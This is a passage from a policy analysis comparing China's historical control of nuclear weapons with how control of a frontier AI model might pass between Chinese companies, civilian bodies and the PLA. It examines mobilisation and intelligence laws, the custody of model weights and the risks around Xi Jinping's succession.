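So a general answered to the premier on the country's most important military project, even though the premier had no formal command over troops. Zhou's authority came from the Politburo's decision and the support of Mao, who chaired the CMC. The committee managed the programme, but Mao made the biggest decisions himself. On paper, the closest equivalent today is the commission for military-civil fusion.

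The committee's control over the programme loosened after the first successes. Zhou delegated its approval powers for the nuclear industry to the Second Ministry, according to Chen, and the committee turned to missiles and satellites. The Second Ministry remained the builder throughout, but it needed the army's help after the Cultural Revolution disrupted the ministries. Work on a land-based test reactor for nuclear submarines began in 1965, and after two years none of its 14 main laboratories was complete. In August 1967 the CMC sent a special letter telling everyone involved to cooperate, and the next year Mao ordered troops to help with construction. The laboratories were complete by the end of 1969, though some still lacked equipment.

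The committee long outlasted the race for the first bomb. Its members were still discussing priorities for nuclear weapons in 1978 and 1979, according to NDU Press (2015).

### Who keeps the warheads?

In May 1965 an air force crew dropped a nuclear bomb from an aircraft that a civilian ministry's factory had refitted. This test gave China a nuclear weapon it could use in war. A year later China created a separate force, the Second Artillery, to operate its nuclear missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chickens Talking With Ducks*, the force added conventional missiles in the late 1980s. It became the Rocket Force at the end of 2015. The first transfers of finished warheads from the ministry to the military are much less well documented than the nuclear tests.

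The new force had little say over nuclear policy. Zhou supervised the drafting of the 1964 pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and Mao and other leaders approved it. *Making China's Nuclear War Plan* (Lewis and Xue, 2012) finds that China had no nuclear strategy of its own until the mid-1980s. When the Second Artillery wrote a strategy textbook in 1996, it accepted the pledge as a fixed limit. According to ThePrint's excerpt, the textbook allowed the force to strike only after a nuclear attack on China, and only on the CMC's order.

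In peacetime, China stores most of its warheads away from their missiles. In a study quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *China's Centralized Warhead Storage* (2010), Mark Stokes, an expert on China's missile forces, described a central storage and handling system under strict CMC control. China seems to have kept this system as its arsenal has grown in recent years. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 620 warheads, and they think it stores nearly all of them apart from their launchers. The main store is in the Qinling mountains of central China. One Rocket Force base oversees the central stockpile, and each of the six regional missile bases has a special unit that stores and transports the warheads assigned to it.

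Storing warheads apart from missiles protects the leadership from disloyal officers as well as from accidents, because a missile commander cannot fire a warhead he doesn't have. But both the depots and the missiles belong to the armed forces. In the United States, a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, kept the early bombs and handed them to the military in stages. The technology therefore did not require military custody, which was a political choice in China.

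Beijing told a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 2026 that its forces raise their alert level on the CMC's orders, which in practice means Xi's. Kristensen and colleagues describe six stages, which analysts have pieced together from Chinese military writing:

1. Units keep up everyday readiness.
2. Missile bases speed up launch preparations and tighten security.
3. The bases, including their air defences and ground crews, go to maximum readiness.
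4. Selected base commanders receive authority to launch, but only once a formal order arrives.
5. A preparatory order sets the timing and sends mobile launchers to their launch sites.
6. The CMC gives the formal order to fire.

If a crisis builds slowly, crews have time to collect the warheads and fit them to the missiles. A surprise attack might not leave them that time, and China has been preparing for that possibility. Since 2020 it has built 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles in three northern desert fields. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that more than 100 of them probably held missiles. Kristensen and colleagues saw no widespread loading in commercial satellite images, though they may have missed it. It is unknown whether any of the missiles in the silos carry warheads.

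The Pentagon also believes China is moving towards an "early warning counterstrike", in which it would launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads landed. The leadership would have only minutes to decide, too little time to bring warheads from a mountain depot, so the missiles would need their warheads already fitted. The CMC would still give the order to fire, but with warheads no longer stored away from the crews, it would have to rely on the crews' obedience and any technical locks to prevent an unauthorised launch.

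Because Xi's purges have led to so many dismissals in the Rocket Force, Kristensen and colleagues think the leadership is unlikely to hand over warheads in normal circumstances. Submarines may be an exception. Some American officials told the researchers that Chinese submarines carry nuclear warheads on patrol, but nobody has confirmed it.

### A warhead and a model

Chinese writers also treat the nuclear programme as a guide to later projects. Chen presents it as a leading example of the state concentrating its resources on one task. He urges China to use the updated version of this approach, the "new national system" that Xi wants for AI, on major scientific projects. The table uses the five powers to compare the bomb with a commercial frontier model.

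| Power | Nuclear weapons | A commercial frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Building | The Second Ministry, with help from the academy | A company |
| Supplying money and compute | The state, with the special committee allotting people and materials | Mostly the company and its investors |
| Permitting release | No equivalent, because nobody sold bombs | The CAC at home; MOFCOM and MOST for exports, if the draft catalogue takes effect |
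| Keeping the weights | The missile force, under the CMC | The company, and anyone with a copy |
| Ordering use | The top leader, through the CMC | Whoever operates a copy |

The nuclear precedent is most useful for understanding who could order the use of frontier AI. The people who built the bomb never gained authority to use it, however much the leaders depended on them. An AI company's staff would be in much the same position if Beijing treated their model as a strategic weapon. The nuclear case also suggests that the CMC would not need its own laboratories, since a civilian organisation can build a weapon for the military if the Party's leaders supervise it closely enough.

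The precedent is much weaker for the power to keep the weights, because a warhead, unlike a model, can be in only one place. When the Second Ministry handed over a warhead, it no longer had it. If Moonshot gave the CMC a copy of its latest model, Moonshot would still have the model, and the CMC could get exclusive custody only by making the company delete its files or by putting guards on its servers. Copying also makes a transfer easier to arrange, because the company could keep its product while the army took what it needed. Beijing might therefore never have to choose a single holder.

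Nuclear weapons are also much harder to reproduce than AI models. China needed more than five years to test a bomb after Moscow withdrew its promise, even though Soviet engineers had helped build its nuclear industry. Withholding a design and a few shipments of equipment could slow a rival state considerably. If the Chinese state took exclusive control of one company's model, its monopoly would last only until a domestic rival caught up.

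The state could redirect the nuclear industry to weapons because no private business depended on it. Chen writes that when weapons work began in earnest, projects in nuclear power, medicine and farming stopped or shrank. If Beijing did the same to DeepSeek, the company would lose the customers and investors who pay for its next model, and China would lose the civilian benefits that the AI+ plan is meant to bring. Leaders would accept those losses only if they thought a model was extremely dangerous or extremely useful. A model trained on secret data for a single military task is more like the bomb, because it has no commercial market. The CMC would have a strong claim to that kind of model from the start.

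The order of events would probably differ with AI too. China's leaders decided to pursue nuclear technology more than nine years before their first test, and the special committee had been working for almost two years by the time of the test. When the bomb was built, everyone involved knew whose orders they were following. An AI company could finish a decisive model before any committee had met to discuss it. Unlike a nuclear explosion, the model could be mistaken for an ordinary product improvement, so the company might not recognise what it had.

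Storage is another difficulty. A warhead can deter an enemy while it sits in a mountain for years, but a model does nothing until somebody loads it onto computers. Encryption could protect the stored files, but once the model was running, its weights would be in the memory of many machines, and the people who maintained those machines might be able to copy them. A working model is therefore more like an armed missile in a silo than a warhead in the Qinling depot, and the CMC would have to trust the model's operators every day.

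A military that holds warheads can go for years without a new design, although it still needs specialists to maintain them. AI models become outdated much faster, so if the CMC held one, it would soon need the developer again. The developer's engineers would therefore have more bargaining power than the Second Ministry's ever did.

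## How could control of a civilian model pass to the military?

In peacetime, the PLA can buy a civilian model or ask the Party's leaders to arrange access to one. It has no publicly known legal power to seize a model on its own. Once the leadership orders mobilisation for war, the state can requisition a company's computers and call up its engineers, but civilian governments would do most of the requisitioning, at the PLA's request.

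### Does private AI already belong to the PLA?

A Hudson Institute article on China's AI ambitions says in parentheses that under Chinese law, anything private companies develop in AI "automatically belongs to the People's Liberation Army", but it doesn't name the law.

No rule passing control of a civilian model to the military appears in the three laws most likely to contain one, which are the National Defence Law, the National Defence Mobilisation Law and the National Intelligence Law. The closest provision is the National Defence Law's rule on "defence assets", which gives the state ownership of technology that results from defence research it directly funds and that serves defence purposes. A model that a company trained with military research money might therefore be state property, but DeepSeek's early models, which a hedge fund paid for, would not be. Even a defence asset belongs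 to the state as a whole, not to the PLA specifically.

The PLA's behaviour is also evidence against the claim. It pays contractors to install models that anyone can download, which would be odd if it owned them.

It is more plausible to make the weaker claim that a Chinese company could not refuse the military for long. But a company under pressure can still bargain. It can ask for money, appeal to a sympathetic ministry, or hand over last year's model without disclosing the new one. As owner, the military would not have to bargain.

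### What the state may take

The three laws differ in who may make demands and when.

| Law | Who may demand | What they may demand | When | What the owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Defence Law (2020) | The state | Equipment, vehicles, premises and other property | When mobilisation requires it | Compensation for direct losses |
| National Defence Mobilisation Law (revised 2026) | Governments at county level or above, at the forces' request | Facilities, equipment, premises and other goods, as well as people's service | After a decision to mobilise, or in an emergency | A receipt, return after use, and compensation for direct losses |
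| National Intelligence Law (2017) | State security, police and military intelligence bodies | "Support, assistance and cooperation", and the use of vehicles, communications equipment and buildings | At any time, for intelligence work | Return after use, fees, and compensation for damage |

The Mobilisation Law has the most detailed procedure. The legislature adopted the law's first revision since 2010 on 28 August 2026, and the revision took effect on 1 October, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). The article numbers and details below come from the April 2026 draft, which the website NPC Observer hosts. The adopted law has two more articles than the draft and may differ from it in places.

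Suppose war breaks out and a PLA unit wants the servers of the imaginary Shenzhen company. Under the draft, the request would go through these steps:

1. The State Council and the CMC propose national or partial mobilisation to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress.
2. The Standing Committee decides, and Xi, as president, issues the order.
3. The unit sends its request to the local government.
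4. If official reserves can't meet the need in time, the government requisitions the servers, registers them and gives the company a receipt.
5. When the unit has finished, the government returns the servers in working order and pays for direct losses.

China Justice Observer's *Law of China on National Defense* shows that the National Defence Law also gives the Standing Committee the power to decide on mobilisation. If a direct threat demands an immediate response, however, the State Council and the CMC may together take the necessary measures without waiting for its decision, reporting to it at the same time. Nothing in the draft lets the CMC requisition a company's property on its own, although Article 66 allows separate rules for exercises and training.

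Commentary on the revision has stressed how much power it adds. Domino Theory's *New law prepares Chinese society for wartime crisis* cites the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, as saying that Beijing may now expropriate property as well as requisition it, and may be able to use the law in situations short of war. The article also quotes Yang Tai-yuan, the chairman of a Taiwanese security association, who calls the law a "blank check" that extends to foreign firms in China.

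Both changes are smaller than they look. Requisition is temporary, while expropriation transfers ownership permanently. The equivalent chapter in Lexis China's *National Defense Mobilization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010) covers only requisition. But the National Defence Law already provided for both, as the National People's Congress text confirms, so the revision mostly brings the mobilisation law into line with it. The 2010 law also had the emergency shortcut, but a threat to China's "development interests" can now justify mobilisation too. An American blockade on chips might count, and it could happen without any fighting.

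OSW's *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), an analysis from a Warsaw think tank, argues that the revision strengthens the direct role of the Party and of Xi, and in effect removes state structures from the decision. The draft gives this reading some support, because it puts the commission that coordinates mobilisation, which used to work under the State Council and the CMC, under the central leadership of the Party. The formal steps still go through the legislature and the cabinet, but it's hard to imagine either rejecting an order that Xi wanted.

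### Servers, weights and engineers

The requisition rules suit computers better than models. The draft defines civil resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other goods, which easily covers a rack of servers. Model weights fit the definition awkwardly because they are a file, and a duty to return them has little effect once somebody has made a copy.

The draft does mention data and software, but in the chapter on military production. Firms with military tasks must stockpile the software they need, and after mobilisation their suppliers must serve them first. If a missile maker used the Shenzhen model in its design work, the model's supplier would have to serve the missile maker before other customers but would not have to surrender the weights. In a war this gap would not cause a long delay, since the requisitioned servers might well hold the weights.

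It's also unclear whether the adopted law mentions AI by name. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) reports that a new Article 8 explicitly brings AI into the mobilization system. Datenna sells software for checking Chinese companies' military links, so it has a commercial reason to read the law broadly. The official notice quotes only a clause on "advanced technologies" and "emerging fields". According to a Kyodo report carried by the Thai site RYT9 on the day the law took effect, observers expect the revision to cover drones and AI, which suggests that they were interpreting general wording.

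A more direct route would be to call up the engineers. After mobilisation, men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 owe defence service under the draft, and the age limits don't apply to specialists needed for particular tasks. Local governments command people who help with disasters and public order, while military bodies command those who support combat, whose original employers keep paying their wages. An engineer could therefore move from a private company into a military chain of command without the state nationalising the company. If the company refused to cooperate, the government could set a deadline, then compel it to comply and fine it.

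Some of the preparation happens in peacetime, when companies must answer surveys about what they could contribute in a war. The NDRC and departments of the CMC also draw up a catalogue of construction projects and products that have to meet military requirements. If a data centre went on that list, the military could influence its design years before needing to use it.

*Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* (Hoffman) argues that Kimi K3 already sits within a legal structure that treats it as a "mobilizable asset". That is a fair description of what could happen in wartime, and a better one than the Hudson Institute's. But the same is true of bulldozers, and the army doesn't direct their use in peacetime. *China’s National Defense Mobilization System* (Thorne 2024) notes that the mobilization system also serves emergencies other than war. However, *China’s Transition to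 a War-Oriented National Defense Mobilization System* (Richter and Wang 2025) traces Beijing's effort to shift the system from emergency response and economic subsidy towards war.

The National Intelligence Law applies without a mobilisation order. Article 7 obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work in accordance with the law and to keep secret what they learn about it. The law covers military intelligence bodies, so a Cyberspace Force unit that spies on foreign networks could ask the Shenzhen company for help without the public knowing. It is debatable whether "support" includes handing over model weights. The law's specific power to requisition covers vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, which suggests that the duty has limits, but a company would take a risk by arguing this in a Chinese court. Of the three laws, this one is the most likely to give the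 military secret access to a closed model in peacetime, though it would not give the military control of the model.

### Four ways it could happen

The military could buy a model, share in a joint programme, benefit from a state takeover or take what it needs in a war. One of these routes could lead to another.

| Path | Trigger | Who decides | Weights, staff and compute | What an outsider might see |
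|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The PLA wants something better than the published models | Military buyers and the company, under civilian rules | The PLA gets a copy, and the company keeps the original, its engineers and its machines | Tenders for closed models, company staff with security clearance |
| Joint programme | Leaders fear falling behind, or want a system no company would build | The Politburo, through a Party commission | Partners share the weights, companies lend engineers, ministries allot machines | Engineers from rival companies at one site, late releases, fewer papers |
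| State takeover | A company defies an order, or its model causes a disaster | The top leaders, acting through ministries | State-appointed managers control all three | New managers, travel bans, changes in company registration |
| Wartime seizure | War over Taiwan or a similar crisis | Xi, through the CMC and the State Council | The PLA copies the weights, directs some engineers and uses requisitioned servers | A mobilisation order, guards at data centres, sudden cloud outages |

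Purchase by the PLA is closest to what happens now, and it would matter more if developers stopped publishing their best weights. A developer could then offer the PLA an older version, or install the model on a military network but keep the training methods to itself. The civilian bodies would lose little control, because they would still license the public product and allocate the chips.

A joint programme would give the army more influence over what gets built. In the Jamestown Foundation's account of the "new national system", companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products at scale, but the account names no Party commission in charge. Ding Xuexiang's science commission would be the natural host, with the CMC as a member and eventual user. Who held the finished weights would depend on the programme's founding decision, which outsiders would probably never read.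 The companies would be reluctant to join, since each would have to show its methods to its competitors.

The fullest published discussion of a takeover is The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. It treats nationalisation as the far end of a range of controls, and expects Beijing to steer companies long before it seizes one. China's leaders already have licensing, procurement, data rules and control over compute, so they have less need than Washington to take formal ownership. The essay lists five conditions under which they might consider harder measures:

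- A company becomes indispensable but resists guidance, especially on military or security work.
- A model contributes to a serious cyber, biological or political incident.
- A military crisis breaks out, or sanctions threaten China's access to compute.
- American or allied laboratories cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives don't suit the state.
- Leading developers rely on foreign computing or capital in ways Beijing finds unacceptable.

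The essay calls the American breakthrough perhaps the most important of these conditions, but predicts that even then the first moves would be tighter licences, compulsory government access, control over who gets compute, and partnerships with national laboratories. Events in 2026 fit that prediction fairly well. Moonshot rents computing power abroad, which comes close to meeting the last of the conditions, and Beijing has responded with export rules and left the company in private hands.

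The essay also finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories have been deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex. The later report from two US House committees about Cyberspace Force visitors at Zhipu weakens this finding slightly, but a few meetings fall far short of deep involvement.

If a takeover did come, the new managers would probably be civilians, because ministries and state-owned companies have people who know how to run a business. The PLA would get its copy of the model as a favoured customer. The state could take control without formally taking ownership, as Russia did in 2023 when it placed the Russian subsidiaries of Danone and Carlsberg under "temporary management" (Kwiatkowski, *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*). Such an arrangement may work less well for an AI laboratory than for a brewery, because a laboratory has to improve its models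 every few months and the people who know how may stop trying.

In a wartime seizure, the CMC would gain the most and have the least time to use it. The PLA could have the weights within hours, but moving a large model onto military networks and connecting it to real plans would take much longer, and a short war might end first. From the first day, the PLA would be unable to use the machines Moonshot rents abroad. The State Council and the CMC could also put telecoms and information networks under wartime control, which would let them give the PLA priority on commercial clouds. That seems more likely than soldiers removing the servers.

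### The case for military control

The argument that the CMC would end up controlling a decisive model usually rests on four premises: the army commands force, keeps secrets better than companies do, already runs closed networks, and was given control of China's nuclear weapons.

The military could take the existing model by force, since nobody at the Shenzhen company could stop a platoon from entering the server room. The civilian side has its own armed police and state security officers, but the paramilitary People's Armed Police has answered to the CMC since 2018. The military couldn't easily obtain the next model by force, however. According to the Cairo Review essay, a nationalised laboratory could fall behind if it lost its best researchers, even with privileged access to state compute. The PLA would struggle to replace them. Jacob Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence,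 the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, lists a lack of skilled AI personnel among the obstacles to the PLA's plans, and the purges since then probably haven't made military service more attractive to well-paid engineers.

This objection about talent assumes that people build models, so it weakens as models become more decisive. If a decisive system could do most of the research needed to build its own successor, the engineers would lose much of their bargaining power, and whoever held the weights and enough chips could manage without them.

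Secrecy seems to be the army's strongest argument for controlling a model, but it doesn't settle whether the army or a civilian body should be in charge. Start-up employees change jobs and talk to investors, and one leaked file could give a rival state the whole advantage. That risk is a reason to keep the number of people small and watch them closely, which civilian bodies can also do. A civilian ministry kept the bomb programme secret, and guarding secrets is part of the Ministry of State Security's job.

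Chinese leaders have also long had reason to worry about a strong army. In 1971 Lin Biao, the defence minister and Mao's chosen successor, died in a plane crash while fleeing the country after an alleged plot against Mao. Xi's accusations against his own generals suggest that he still worries about this, and a model that could help a plotter would add to his worry. He might therefore want the PLA to have a version that is good at war but knows nothing about the Party.

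A model that helps with secret war plans has to run on the closed network that holds them, so the PLA would need a copy on its own servers. That doesn't establish that the PLA could run the model for every military use. A few racks might be enough for a planning staff, but weapons research could need thousands of copies running at once, probably more than the PLA's own chips could handle. Mobilisation could give the PLA the companies' machines, but this would take computing capacity from the banks, hospitals and factories that also use them.

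The main difference between a frontier model and a nuclear bomb is that the model also has great commercial value, which Beijing would lose by restricting it to military use. That is a strong reason not to give the military exclusive control, but little reason not to give it a copy.

The premises are good reasons to expect the PLA to receive a decisive model and direct its use in war. They are much weaker evidence that the PLA would hold the only copy or would not need the people who made the model.

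### Does it matter, if Xi heads both sides?

Arguably, civilian bodies and the military are not really competing for control of a model, because Xi leads the Party and chairs the CMC. The director of a civilian laboratory answers to him through the ministries, and a military commander answers to him through the CMC, so he can order or forbid the model's use, or transfer the model to the other side, at any time. OSW's reading of the mobilisation law gives this argument some support, and Jacob Stokes describes a leadership that wants firm political control, above all over nuclear weapons and other strategic forces.

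The argument is right for a single major decision. Xi would decide whether to shut down a foreign power grid, for example, and it would make little difference whose computers were used. The argument also explains why a public struggle between the CAC and the generals is unlikely, since neither could win without Xi's support.

Xi would never see most of what a general-purpose model does. If the Shenzhen model found 500 unknown flaws in software that both Chinese and American companies use, a civilian holder, with banks and hospitals to protect, would be inclined to have most of them repaired. The Cyberspace Force would be inclined to leave the best ones unrepaired for use in attacks. Xi might set a general policy, but other people would apply it to each flaw, and the choice of holder would settle many of those cases by default.

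Xi would also depend on whoever controls the model for advice about it. Suppose the generals report that the model can plan a blockade of Taiwan, but the company's engineers think its forecasts become unreliable when the enemy does something unusual. Xi can't check for himself who is right. The engineers can raise their doubts with him through Cai Qi or Ding Xuexiang if their company still reports to civilian officials, but if they work under a general, they have to go through the general whose plan those doubts would undermine.

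Military and civilian holders of a model would also have reasons to hide different things from Xi. An officer whose predecessors disappeared has a strong reason to report that the system works, which would make Xi overconfident in it. A founder who fears new restrictions has a reason to play down what the system can do, and Xi would become complacent as a result. This is an argument for giving both sides copies and comparing their reports, although doing so would double the number of places from which the weights could leak.

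The argument that relies on Xi holding both posts fails if he is ill, dead or about to leave office. He is 73 and has no obvious successor. Under the constitution, the vice-president takes over if the presidency falls vacant, but there is no such rule for the CMC chairman. The posts of Party leader and CMC chairman could also go to different people, as they did in Hu Jintao's first years as Party leader. Military and civilian models would then be under different leaders.

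The last time a leader died in office with the succession in dispute, control of a few key organisations mattered more than formal rank. Mao died on 9 September 1976. On 6 October his successor, Hua Guofeng, had Mao's widow and her three closest allies arrested. Hua relied on Ye Jianying, a vice-chairman of the CMC, and on Wang Dongxing, who controlled the leaders' bodyguards and ran the Party's General Office, as Cai Qi does now. A system that could track rivals and read their messages would have greatly helped either faction in those four weeks. Whoever had the passwords could have used it before the leadership agreed on who had the authority to order its use.
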